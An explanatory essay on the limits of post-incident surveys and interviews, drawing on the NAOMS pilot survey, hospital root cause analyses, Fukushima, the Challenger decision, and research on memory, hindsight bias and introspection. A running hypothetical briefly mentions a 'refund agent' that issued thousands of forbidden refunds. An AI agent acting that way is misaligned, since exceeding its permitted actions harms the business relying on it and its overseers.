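NASA designed the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) to measure how often things went wrong. From spring 2001 to December 2004, interviewers completed 25,720 phone interviews with randomly chosen airline pilots. They asked how many times in a recent period the pilot's aircraft had hit a bird, had an engine failure, met severe turbulence and so on. NASA also ran a smaller survey of general aviation pilots, and planned surveys of controllers, flight attendants and mechanics but never carried them out.

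The researchers took unusual care in preparing their questions. To find out how pilots organise their memories, they asked 14 pilots to sort cards describing 96 events into piles of similar events. They gave another 36 pilots different kinds of hints and counted how many events each pilot could recall. Pilots remembered most when the hints combined the cause of an event with the phase of flight, so the researchers grouped the questions that way.

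NASA also had to decide how far back to ask pilots to remember. Five pilots filled in a calendar from memory with every take-off and landing of the past four weeks, then did it again at home from their logbooks. After comparing the two versions, the project's survey expert recommended asking about only the past week. However, few pilots have an engine failure in any given week, so NASA would have needed far more interviews to count rare events. Pilots are also less likely to forget an engine failure than a routine landing. The team tried periods from one week to six months in a trial, tested 30, 60 and 90 days during the first year of the survey itself, and settled on 60 days as a compromise. GAO points out that, apart from the logbook exercise, nobody checked whether pilots' answers were accurate for any of these periods.

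The sample was weaker than the questionnaire. NASA drew it from a public FAA register, partly to stay independent of the regulator and the airlines. From 2000, pilots could remove their names from this register, and the main pilots' union had given its members a form letter to do so. The register also didn't show who worked for an airline, so the researchers selected pilots with certain qualifications. This left a pool of about 36,000 of an estimated 100,000 pilots, with too many captains and pilots of large aircraft.

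NAOMS staff often cited an 80% participation rate, which the press reported as the response rate. That figure excluded the roughly 24% of sampled pilots whom interviewers never found. GAO calculated a response rate of about 64% if all of these pilots were eligible, or 67% if they were eligible as often as the pilots who were found. Either is still twice Shiller's rate. The researchers had planned to check for nonresponse bias but didn't, partly because they thought participation was high enough.

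### More events than the official counts

Beamish (2007) reported in the Associated Press article *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety* that pilots polled by NASA had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they should not be) as official monitoring systems showed. The comparison came from an unnamed person familiar with the results. The FAA questioned NASA's methods.

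Both counts could be correct despite the gap, because the FAA required pilots to report a bird strike only if it caused significant damage, whereas NASA's interviewers asked about all strikes. Aviation researchers have estimated that as many as 80% of bird strikes never reach the FAA's database. But two pilots in the same cockpit could both report the same strike to NASA, which would inflate any estimate of the total unless analysts corrected for it.

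The Associated Press had spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, partly because publication might affect public confidence in the airlines and their "commercial welfare". It had also told its contractor to delete the data from its computers. After the story appeared in October 2007, Congress told NASA to stop any destruction of records. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, said he had already ordered the records kept and would reconsider how much to release. In a 2007 letter, *Gordon, Miller, Udall, Costello State the Urgency of Receiving the NAOMS Survey*, members of Congress noted that Griffin had since dropped the commercial argument and that NASA was now relying on its promise of confidentiality to pilots.

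The second argument was better, but the danger to airline pilots was probably small. Interviewers had not asked for the date, flight or airline of any event, and the contractor stored answers separately from names. GAO thought it unlikely that anyone could identify an airline pilot from the raw data, though the risk was greater for general aviation pilots who flew rare types of aircraft. Other US agencies let approved researchers use sensitive records under strict conditions, and NASA could have arranged the same before the first interview. Instead, it had to remove details afterwards. It grouped interview dates by year in the version it released, so outside researchers could not check whether an event was more common in winter.

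The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) advises against using this public version to calculate rates or trends. The council's committee found that many answers were implausibly large and that pilots often rounded their numbers. It suggested that interviewers could have asked pilots to check their logbooks. They could also have questioned unlikely answers, but the project's staff had not wanted to second-guess pilots. Some questions were vague. One asked about "hard landings", and even the pilots on the committee could not agree on what that meant.

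GAO was more favorable and called the project a successful proof of concept. The two verdicts are compatible because GAO mainly judged whether such a survey could work, while the committee had to decide, without seeing the original data, whether anyone should rely on the altered version. NASA had shown that thousands of pilots would answer detailed questions about safety, but it had not shown that their answers gave accurate rates.

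### Crew accounts and flight recorders

When a crew survives an accident, investigators usually interview the pilots separately. They let each one tell the story without interruption before asking about particular moments. They can then compare the answers with the cockpit voice recorder, which captures what the crew said, and the flight data recorder, which captures speed, height and the position of the controls.

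Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines. He told investigators that he reached the best gliding speed soon after the bird strike and kept to it for most of the descent. The flight data recorder showed that the aircraft flew more slowly than that, but he had been too busy to watch his speed closely. His explanation for landing on the river had much better support. While still in the air, he told the controller by radio that he could not reach the runway on offer, and the recording of that call confirmed what he believed about his options before he knew the outcome.

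A single flight can't establish how accurate pilots' accounts are in general, but the National Research Council's committee, which included several pilots, expected similar errors in NAOMS. Interviewers had asked how many degrees an aircraft rolled in another's wake, how much its speed changed in a sudden shift of wind, and whether it had come within 500 feet of another aircraft. The committee argued that pilots in such situations are too busy recovering control to measure these things. Pilots also may not know what caused an event. Smoke in the cabin may have started in an engine, and an apparent engine failure may be a fault in the engine's control system.

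A pilot's mistaken belief that an engine has failed may be the correct explanation for why the pilot shut it down, even though it would be an error in a count of engine failures. A flight data recorder would show the fault and the shutdown but not the belief. The voice recorder would capture the belief only if the pilot had said something aloud about it.

### Counting events without asking why

Most of the NAOMS questions began with "how many times". In one, interviewers asked how often a crew had accepted an air traffic control clearance that their aircraft could not comply with. The committee noted that a pilot might accept such a clearance and only then discover the problem, or might accept it knowing that the aircraft would probably fail to comply. Even a perfectly accurate count would not separate these cases. Better information about the aircraft's limits might help in the first case.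 In the second, the remedy would depend on why the pilot didn't refuse, which might be habit, time pressure or reluctance to argue with a controller.

Sometimes the reason for a change in pilots' behavior is fairly clear without asking. Pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passenger disturbances about 800 times per 100,000 flying hours before September 11, 2001, and about 300 times afterwards. Given the timing, the drop was probably a response to the attacks.

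FAA officials had asked for more detailed questions about the causes of some events. The NASA team mostly declined, because changing the wording partway through would have made it harder to compare one year with the next. They also feared that pilots would report fewer events if questions seemed to assign blame. These were sensible choices for a survey meant to track trends, but the reasons behind events had to come from other sources.

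The project could not use the survey to find pilots who had accepted impossible clearances and then phone some of them back to ask why, as ASRS analysts can do with people who report to them. Because of NASA's precautions, nobody could match the answers to a name once an interview was over. The project even dropped a plan to call some pilots again just to check their answers.

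## What have surveys and interviews added after failures in hospitals, a nuclear plant and spaceflight?

NASA's phone interviewers counted errors and left the explanations to others. Hospitals more often start from a single error and look for its causes. The inquiries into the Fukushima nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did the same, with far larger staffs. By the time researchers in these fields run a survey or interview study, official reviewers have usually questioned some of the people involved.

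### Root cause analysis in hospitals

After a serious error, many hospitals do a root cause analysis, in which a small team traces the event back to its causes and recommends changes. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The team asks why and learns that she picked up the wrong box. It asks why again and learns that the ward keeps two strengths of the drug side by side in nearly identical boxes. It might then ask why the hospital buys boxes that look so alike. This technique is called the "five whys", and its purpose is to find causes beyond the nurse's mistake that the hospital can change.

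Review teams in Hong Kong's public hospitals often stopped at staff behaviour when they looked for the causes of an incident. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, read all 214 root cause analyses from the city's 43 public hospitals and institutes for October 2016 to September 2018. Most (64%) concerned medication errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient. Of the 504 root causes the teams listed, Kwok and colleagues classed 249 (49%) as faults in the system (such as poor equipment, training or communication), 233 (46%) as staff behaviour, and 22 (4%) as patient factors.

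The 46% depends heavily on how the researchers classified failures to follow a policy or guideline, which made up 152 of the 233 behavioural causes. The British scheme they used puts these failures under the task, but the researchers moved them to staff behaviour because safety specialists treat a violation as a human failure. If they had left them under the task, behaviour would have accounted for only 16% of the causes.

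The teams' use of the word "violation" is more revealing than the percentage. Strictly, a violation is deliberate, but many teams wrote that someone had violated a guideline and then explained that the person had forgotten a checking step or had not been aware of the situation. They gave no evidence of intent and did not investigate further. This would put a nurse who forgets a check in the same category as one who skips it because six patients are waiting, and retraining would probably do little for either.

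Training and education nevertheless made up 466 of the 760 recommendations. The researchers rated 82% of the 760 as weak, mostly because those recommendations relied on people changing their behaviour. After one patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, the team blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. It didn't say what was unclear, and it recommended telling other staff about the incident. Kwok and colleagues attribute such reports partly to inexperience, since the authority that runs the hospitals had last held central training in the method in 2009.

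Critics in England have raised similar doubts. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed 19 studies of the National Health Service and found that root cause analysis was the most commonly cited investigation method. Several studies reported weaknesses in how hospitals learned from the results. In one, which covered 48 suicides among patients of a mental health trust, six of the reports identified no root cause. The trust already instructed investigators to start soon after the event, before memories faded, and to interview the staff involved. A trust can therefore question staff early and still publish a report that leaves out their reasons.

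The Hong Kong reports often don't explain why someone departed from a guideline, which meets the first condition for a missed reason. They can't meet the second condition because Kwok and colleagues read the reports but did not interview the staff, so they couldn't find out what the reasons were.

### Ten conversations about a medicine cabinet

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test on one nursing unit at a large hospital in Los Angeles. The unit's leaders chose a recurring problem to investigate, in which nurses took the wrong medicine, or medicine for the wrong patient, from an automated dispensing machine. The researchers compared two sources of information about its causes: nurses' own written incident reports, only four of which were directly relevant, and ten short interviews, six with nurses on the unit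 and four with other informants.

The researchers identified 21 contributing factors. Seventeen came only from the interviews, one came only from an incident report, and three came from both. Interviewees talked most about interruptions. The machine stood in an open area beside the nurses' station, where anyone passing could start a conversation with a nurse who was picking out drugs. Nurses seldom reported interruptions because they happened so often that they seemed a normal part of the job.

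Better forms would probably not have produced the same result. The researchers had trained the nurses to describe contributing factors in their written reports, but the nurses did not describe more of them. In the six months before the pilot, 48 medication reports contained 53 contributing factors, and during the pilot, 41 reports contained 39. In conversation, an interviewer could ask what a nurse meant, and nurses who came in twos and threes prompted one another. Seferian and colleagues also suspect that nurses were more open with neutral outsiders who weren't recording them than in written reports for their supervisors.

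The ratio of 17 to 21 still overstates the advantage of interviews. Ten conversations with follow-up questions should yield more factors than four short reports, and nobody checked whether each factor had contributed to an error. As the interviews went on, the researchers increasingly asked people to comment on factors that others had mentioned, which makes agreement easier to get. The nurses were also explaining a type of mistake that happened on their unit rather than one they had made themselves, which is easier to be frank about but further from what a post-incident survey has to find out.

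Incident reports are not official reviews, so the study doesn't show that interviews outperform a root cause analysis. The hospital's medication safety staff had already looked into these errors and shared their findings with the researchers, and the count of 21 factors doesn't show which ones the staff already knew about. Interruptions are plausibly a reason that reviews missed, since anyone could see where the machine stood, but it isn't clear that any review had missed them. The interviews improved on the written reports mostly because the researchers asked differently. The researchers have since begun a randomised trial on 20 nursing units.

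Knowing about the interruptions did not lead to a strong remedy. The unit put a "quiet zone" sign on the machine and began to defer non-urgent calls from families during the morning medication round. On the Hong Kong researchers' scale, a warning sign is a weak remedy and reducing distractions is a medium one.

### Doctors and the mistakes they remember

Asking people about their own errors is harder, and an anonymous questionnaire is one way to do it. For *Do House Officers Learn From Their Mistakes?*, Wu, Folkman and colleagues (1991) asked 254 junior doctors in three US internal medicine training programmes to describe a serious mistake, and 114 (45%) replied. The patient had a serious adverse outcome in 90% of the cases and died in 31%.

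Only 54% of the doctors had discussed the mistake with the senior physician responsible, and 24% had told the patient or the family. Some of these mistakes had probably never reached a reviewer. If so, the questionnaire provided evidence of the mistakes themselves as well as the doctors' explanations. It could do this because the researchers promised anonymity and asked doctors directly, without waiting for a hospital to open a case.

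The explanations are much weaker evidence than the admissions. About 41% of the doctors said that fatigue had contributed. Long shifts make this believable, but tiredness is also a more comfortable explanation than ignorance. The researchers could not compare the anonymous answers with duty rosters or patients' notes, so these reasons remain unconfirmed by the two-part test. The 55% who didn't reply may also have included the doctors with the most to hide, or the busiest ones.

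### Warnings at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people, from plant employees to the former prime minister, Naoto Kan, with their consent and for about 1,479 hours in total. It had interviewed 456 of them by mid-December 2011. The plant's operator, TEPCO, interviewed about 600 employees for its own inquiry, according to the press analysis *Concerned about Fukushima compensation, TEPCO passes the buck*.

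Japan's parliament set up a third inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which published its report in July 2012. Besides holding interviews and hearings, it sent a questionnaire to about 5,500 people who had been working at the plant on the day of the earthquake, and 2,415 (44%) replied. Few said that anyone had told them, when they evacuated the site, that the reactors might be in danger.

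The other two inquiries could hardly have established this from interviews alone. Most of the people at the plant that day worked for contractors, so TEPCO's interviews with its own employees would have missed them. The government Investigation Committee's account of its methods lists interviews, site visits and documents, but no survey of the workforce. Some of its 772 interviewees may well have said that nobody warned them. But investigators choose interviewees for what they are likely to know, so they can't use the answers to estimate how many workers went without a warning.

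TEPCO also had reasons to interpret its interviews favorably. In a document issued with its interim findings, TEPCO wrote that interviews and discussions at the plant had shown how hard the workers tried. According to the press analysis, the company accepted by its final report in June 2012 that there had been confusion at the plant early in the crisis, but blamed most of it on interference by government officials. One advantage of the parliamentary questionnaire was that workers were not being questioned by their employer.

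The finding about warnings shows what workers had been told, which helps explain how they behaved. But it still isn't a missed reason, because it doesn't explain why their supervisors hadn't warned them. The supervisors may have kept quiet to avoid panic, or may not have known of the danger themselves.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the danger spread poorly inside the plant. Reactor 1 had an isolation condenser, a backup system that cools the reactor without electric pumps. According to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which reviewed the disaster after ten years, there was a perception in the control room that the condenser was not working, but this did not reach the emergency headquarters, in another building, as the control room's general view. Even the 27 people around the headquarters table, including the plant director, did not share information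 well. Supervisors elsewhere on the site may therefore have had no warning to pass on. This account does not show what any particular supervisor believed when he sent his crew home. To learn that, the parliamentary commission would have had to question the supervisors separately.

The Fukushima questionnaire helped because it asked more people, not because it asked them sooner. It went out about a year after the accident, when the government had already done hundreds of interviews. The delay probably mattered less for a simple question, such as whether anyone had given a warning, than it would have for a question about motives. Still, a year of news coverage could have changed what workers thought counted as a warning.

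### Why NASA kept flying with a known fault

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two booster rockets through a joint that a pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to seal. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and forecasters had predicted an overnight low of 22°F. On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three locations prepared to discuss the forecast by telephone, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred off the line, excluded the engineers from the final decision, and approved the launch.

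The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, called the launch decision flawed. It concluded that the people who made the decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's first written recommendation, or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers had changed position. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The Commission also blamed NASA and Thiokol management for failing to recognise the problem, failing to fix it and finally treating it as "an acceptable flight risk".

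Ignorance can explain the decision of the most senior officials, but not why engineers and managers who had known about the O-rings for years kept approving flights. A common explanation was that middle managers had understood the danger and suppressed it to keep to the schedule. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent some nine years on the background to the accident. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on archives and interviews, she reached a different explanation.

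Vaughan's explanation is a cycle that repeated over many flights. A booster comes back with slight burning on an O-ring, which the design had not allowed for. Engineers formally record it as a possible danger and study it. They find that the ring still sealed the joint and that a second ring backed it up, so they formally accept the risk. The shuttle flies again and returns safely. When a later booster comes back with worse damage, they compare it with the damage they last accepted instead of with the original design, and they accept that too.

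She called this the "normalization of deviance". It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or concealing anything, and each safe return looks like proof that the last judgement was right. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra sealant. Their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had to overturn a judgement they had helped make, but lacked clear enough data on cold weather to do it.

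PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a note for people who work on patient safety, calls Vaughan's book of the same name a model of root cause analysis on a system-wide scale. By contrast, the Hong Kong hospital teams, who had eight weeks to submit a report, often recorded a breach of the rules and stopped there. Vaughan examined what NASA's rules had required and concluded that the supposed violations were mostly misunderstandings of the agency's procedures.

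Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, accepts much of this, including that people followed procedure and widely believed the O-rings were safe. But he points out that following the rules doesn't prove good faith, because someone who privately feared an accident could have completed the same reviews and signed the same forms. He thinks Vaughan's argument that there was no misconduct too often amounts to insisting that people followed the rules, which tends to assume what she needs to prove.

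He also notes that she seems to have had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where the engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. Their advice not to launch was extremely unusual, and they gave it without hard data. Engineers who had been uneasy for some time would be at least as likely to do that as engineers who had come to regard the fault as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and the loss of human life. He wrote it six months before the accident, so hindsight can't have shaped it. At least one engineer close to the problem had therefore not accepted the fault as normal, though the managers who read such warnings may still have done so.

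Boisjoly also disputed the innocent explanation of what happened that night. In *Ethical Decisions*, an essay published by the Online Ethics Center, he describes the Thiokol managers' private discussion as an unethical forum that produced the decision to launch. He had argued against the launch during the telephone conference, so he knew much more about the conference than a later researcher could, but he also had a strong interest in how people judged the managers who overruled him. His account is partly compatible with Vaughan's, because years of honest misjudgement could have made it easier for managers to override their engineers that evening.

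Vaughan's account comes closer than anything from the hospitals or Fukushima to identifying a reason that the official investigation missed, but it is not a clear case. The Rogers Commission had already written that managers treated the fault as acceptable, though it did not convincingly explain how competent people had come to do so. NASA's flight reviews, written before the accident, support Vaughan's account of the sequence of official decisions. They are weaker evidence of what each person privately believed, since people write such documents partly to justify a launch.

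She had no advantage from asking sooner, because the Commission had heard three full days of testimony about unheeded safety warnings before the end of February 1986. Larry Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, described to the Commission the events leading up to the launch, and even then he could give only approximate times for some of them. She also did not depend mainly on finding new witnesses, because her archival sources included transcripts of interviews by the Commission's own staff.

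The Commission had about four months to explain what went wrong with the launch. Vaughan had the advantage of years to ask why each decision had seemed reasonable at the time, and she could follow the same fault through years of flight reviews.

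## How fast does memory of a decision change?

Memory of events fades over weeks and months, so investigators who ask early usually get fuller accounts. But people's memory of what they expected can change as soon as they learn the outcome, before any investigator could arrive. An early survey therefore preserves accounts of actions better than accounts of beliefs.

### How recall goes wrong

The manager who approved the refund agent could misremember her decision in several ways, the simplest of which is forgetting. In an experiment with a simulated crime, Turtle and Yuille (1994) found that people questioned after three weeks recalled about 43% fewer details than people questioned straight away.

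A decision-maker could also misdate an event. One common error, which survey researchers call telescoping, is to remember an event as more recent than it was. A pilot whom NASA asked about the past 60 days might have included an engine failure from three months earlier. After an incident, even an error of an hour can matter. A manager who learned of a fault at five o'clock may remember knowing about it at four, when she gave her approval.

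Other people's accounts can also become part of a person's memory. If colleagues spend the week after the failure telling one another that everybody knew the test was unreliable, the manager may come to remember thinking so herself. And because she now knows about the thousands of forbidden refunds, she may believe, through hindsight bias, that she had expected trouble.

### What students remembered of the Challenger explosion

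In January 1986, about 23 hours after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, 106 psychology students at Emory University filled in a questionnaire about how they had heard the news. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked 44 of them the same questions 32 months later. Harsch (2010) reports in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* that only 11 of the 44 remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

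Neisser and Harsch scored how well each student's two accounts agreed on where they had been, what they had been doing and who had told them, with a bonus point for agreement on the time and the other people present. The average score was 2.95 out of 7. Three students got full marks, and 15 scored 0 or 1. The scoring was lenient, since a student who named the wrong friend as the source still got half the points for that question. Yet the students' average confidence rating was 4.17 out of 5, and the more confident students were not significantly more accurate.

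*Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), Neisser and Harsch's chapter on the study, gives both accounts by a student they call RT. In the first, some people walked into her religion class and started talking about the explosion, and she watched the television coverage in her room after class. In 1988 she remembered first hearing about it from a news flash while watching television with her roommate. She rated her confidence in where she was, how she heard and who was with her at 5 out of 5.

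RT had watched the coverage on television, but only after hearing the news another way. Neisser and Harsch suggested that many students had mistaken the memory of a real, later moment for the moment they heard the news. The day after the explosion, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television, and by 1988, 45% did. The same mistake could badly mislead an investigation, where it often matters when a manager first heard of a problem, not just whether she did.

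In spring 1989, Harsch interviewed 40 of the students and tried to bring the original memories back. She asked them to picture their surroundings, recall their feelings, go through the events backwards and describe the rest of that day. Finally, she showed them what they had written in 1986. Nobody whose account had been wrong recovered the original memory, even after seeing their own handwriting. One student suggested that the mistakes must be in the 1986 version, because he had filled it in quickly.

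Most students' accounts had barely changed between 1988 and 1989. The students whose accounts from those two years matched best were also the most confident, whether or not either account matched the one they gave in 1986. An investigator who trusts a witness for telling the same story twice may therefore be accepting a mistake the witness has repeated.

### When memories of September 11 changed

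Neisser and Harsch waited more than two years before asking again, so they couldn't tell when the memories had changed. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) narrowed this down in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*. They recruited people in several US cities between September 17 and 21, 2001, and surveyed them again after 11 months, 35 months and almost ten years. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four surveys.

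Each survey asked the same six questions about how people had learned of the attack, such as where they were and whom they first talked to. After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched those from the first survey. The figure fell another 7 percentage points by the third year and then stayed roughly level until the tenth. Average confidence remained above 4 out of 5 throughout, and after ten years it had almost no relation to consistency.

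Most of the change therefore took place in the first 11 months. There was no survey in between, so it may have happened within a few weeks or gradually over the year. The pattern may not hold for every event. Hirst and colleagues cite a study of memories of the O. J. Simpson verdict that found little forgetting after 15 months and much more after 32. Some of the first answers may also have been wrong, so they are an imperfect standard for judging later ones.

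Wrong answers tended to persist. One respondent wrote in the first survey that she had been sitting in her office when she heard. In the second she wrote that she had been standing on the street, and in the two later surveys she again said she had been outside the office.

Memory of facts about the attack itself changed differently, because people kept hearing those facts. In the first survey, 90% of respondents knew where President Bush had been at the time, but only 60% did after 11 months. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* then drew attention to footage of Bush in a classroom. In the survey three months after its release, 90% of those who had seen the film answered correctly, as did 80% of those who hadn't, probably because of discussion of the film.

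This correction helps an investigator establish the facts of the incident, but not what someone knew at the time. After an incident, staff read old emails, news reports and draft timelines. This reading may make their accounts more accurate about the failure but less accurate about what they knew when they made the decision.

Both studies concern hearing news, which is much briefer than making a decision. A manager who worked on a launch for weeks probably remembers it better than a student remembers who mentioned the shuttle, and she has messages to remind her. But unlike the students, she might have something to gain from a changed story.

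### How knowing the outcome changes remembered beliefs

In the classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted 2003). One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff gave each of these groups a different outcome, so most of them read something false.

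In one version of the experiment, students who had not read an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff then gave 80 other students an outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average increase was still 9.2 points, not significantly less than before. Shiller made a similar request of investors in 1987, and he had good reason to warn that the crash might have coloured their memories.

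Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. According to one line in the account of the war, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this line's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a failed test that a manager took for another false alarm on Tuesday may look like an obvious warning a week later, both to her and to the people investigating her.

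These students were judging wars they had no part in. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth came closer to a decision-maker's situation by testing whether people remembered their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they really were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not. The researchers could detect this change only because they had the original estimates.

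*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports a similar shift among 399 people who stated their confidence before doing a task. Afterwards, they remembered their confidence as closer to their performance than it had been. The effect was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found hindsight bias among 890 people, but Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find it among 431 Brazilians. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations. A blog post by Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who found no support for the idea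 that researchers who register their plans in advance are less prone to hindsight bias. They concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

Hindsight bias is common enough that investigators should expect it, but it varies too much for them to correct it, for example by taking ten points off everyone's remembered estimate.

### Why beliefs are harder to recover than actions

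A manager who misremembers when she approved something can correct the time from the log, but she seldom has a record of how worried she was. Even if she tries to remember honestly, she already knows what happened, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations.

Inner states may also be harder to remember. Among the 391 people who completed the first three September 11 surveys, only 42% of answers about how they had felt on hearing the news were the same after 11 months, compared with 63% across all six questions. Knowing the outcome can't easily explain this gap, because respondents already knew about the attack when they first answered.

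The records of beliefs that do exist come mostly from luck, as with Captain Sullenberger's radio call, or from long preparation, as with Vanguard's regular surveys.

### Interviews that help people remember

The cognitive interview is a method for getting more information from witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, including the surroundings and their own feelings, and then to report everything, however trivial. The interviewer may also ask for the events in reverse order or from another person's position. Harsch borrowed several of these prompts for her interviews in 1989.

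This method takes one interviewer per witness, which is impractical when there are dozens of witnesses. Gabbert and colleagues developed the Self-Administered Interview for such cases in 2009, as a written form that witnesses fill in by themselves soon after the event. Following its instructions, they picture the scene again and write down everything they remember. They then add details about the people involved, sketch the scene and answer prompts about things like the weather and how well they could see.

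*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 15 to 19 comparisons for each measure. All came from experiments with staged or filmed events, so the researchers could count errors. An older meta-analysis of the cognitive interview covered 55 comparisons and nearly 2,500 interviewees. The table shows, in standard deviations, the differences in the number of details.

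| Comparison | Correct details | Incorrect details | Share of details that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview against a standard interview | +0.87 | +0.28 | 85% against 82% |
| Self-Administered Interview against other first accounts | +0.99 | +0.75 | About 2 points lower |
| Later accounts by people who had completed the form earlier, against those who had not | +0.56 | −0.32 (not statistically significant) | About 3 points higher |

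People who use either method say more, but some of what they add is wrong. The extra detail is usually worth having when an investigator can check it against a log, and less worthwhile when there is nothing to check it against.

The gain from the written form also depends on what it is compared with. In 14 of the 17 comparisons of correct details in first accounts, witnesses without the form wrote down whatever they could remember. In the other three, they answered structured questions, and the form had no clear advantage. Much of its benefit may therefore come from asking specific questions, which any careful questionnaire could do. Two of the form's developers, Fiona Gabbert and Lorraine Hope, are among Horry's co-authors, though they make it available to police and researchers for free. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger gains in correct details.

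A full interview may be weeks away after an incident, so the form's benefit for later accounts would matter most then. But only three of the 19 comparisons involved a gap of more than a week. *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson) found that the form improved first accounts but did not lead to more correct details one to two weeks later. Even if the form does nothing for memory, investigators have what the witness wrote on the first day. The Challenger students had forgotten their original accounts, and the questionnaires were the only record of them.

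In these experiments, researchers scored witnesses' memory of what they had seen, not of what they had believed or expected. Picturing a control room again may help an engineer remember what was on the screen, but she will still know what happened next. Fischhoff's students did little better when he asked them to ignore the outcome.

### Asking at once or after a night's sleep

Investigators disagree about how soon to interview a police officer who has fired a weapon. Some US departments wait a day or more before the formal interview. Supporters of waiting argue that extreme stress makes recall patchy at first and that sleep helps consolidate the memory. Critics reply that details fade in the meantime, and that the officer may talk to colleagues, watch video of the shooting or work out a defence.

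The experiments on the written form give little support to the stress argument. In one experiment that Horry and colleagues include, witnesses who used the form reported an average of 21.0 correct details under high stress and 21.6 under low stress. Those who wrote freely reported 12.6 and 14.1. About 98% of the details were correct in all four groups, so stress may have reduced the number of correct details by one or two, but it did not make the accounts less reliable. However, these witnesses had only watched an event. A laboratory can't reproduce the stress of having just shot someone, so the argument for waiting may still hold in the most extreme cases.

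Horry and colleagues cite two studies in which the form produced a smaller gain in correct details when witnesses completed it after a delay of 24 hours or more. Most people sleep within 24 hours, so these studies are a rough test of the argument about sleep. The result counts against waiting, though a delay combines any benefit of sleep with the effect of forgetting over time.

Investigators can ask both soon after the incident and again later. Police in England and Wales can take a brief account at or near the scene and hold the full interview later. Asking early is unlikely to spoil the later answers, since Hirst and colleagues cite evidence that the number of times people are asked has no apparent effect on consistency. A short written account on the first day, followed by a longer conversation after some rest, would address most of the concerns about asking too early or too late.

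How much a delay of a few days matters depends on the question. Investigators should ask about times, the order of events and who said what before people have compared stories or read a timeline. Research on memories of public events mostly suggests that a first account given within about a week is early enough to serve as a baseline, though some researchers prefer a day or two. When investigators ask what someone expected to happen, the delay probably matters less than whether that person has learned the outcome. Occasionally an investigator will reach someone who hasn't, such as an engineer who went home before the system failed. It would be worth asking what that engineer expected before explaining the reason for the call.

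## Do people know the reasons for their own decisions?

An engineer may be wrong about why she acted even if she has forgotten nothing and has not heard about the failure. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people usually work out what would plausibly make a person do it and mistake this for remembering. Their answers are sometimes correct, mainly when the real cause is obvious.

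### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

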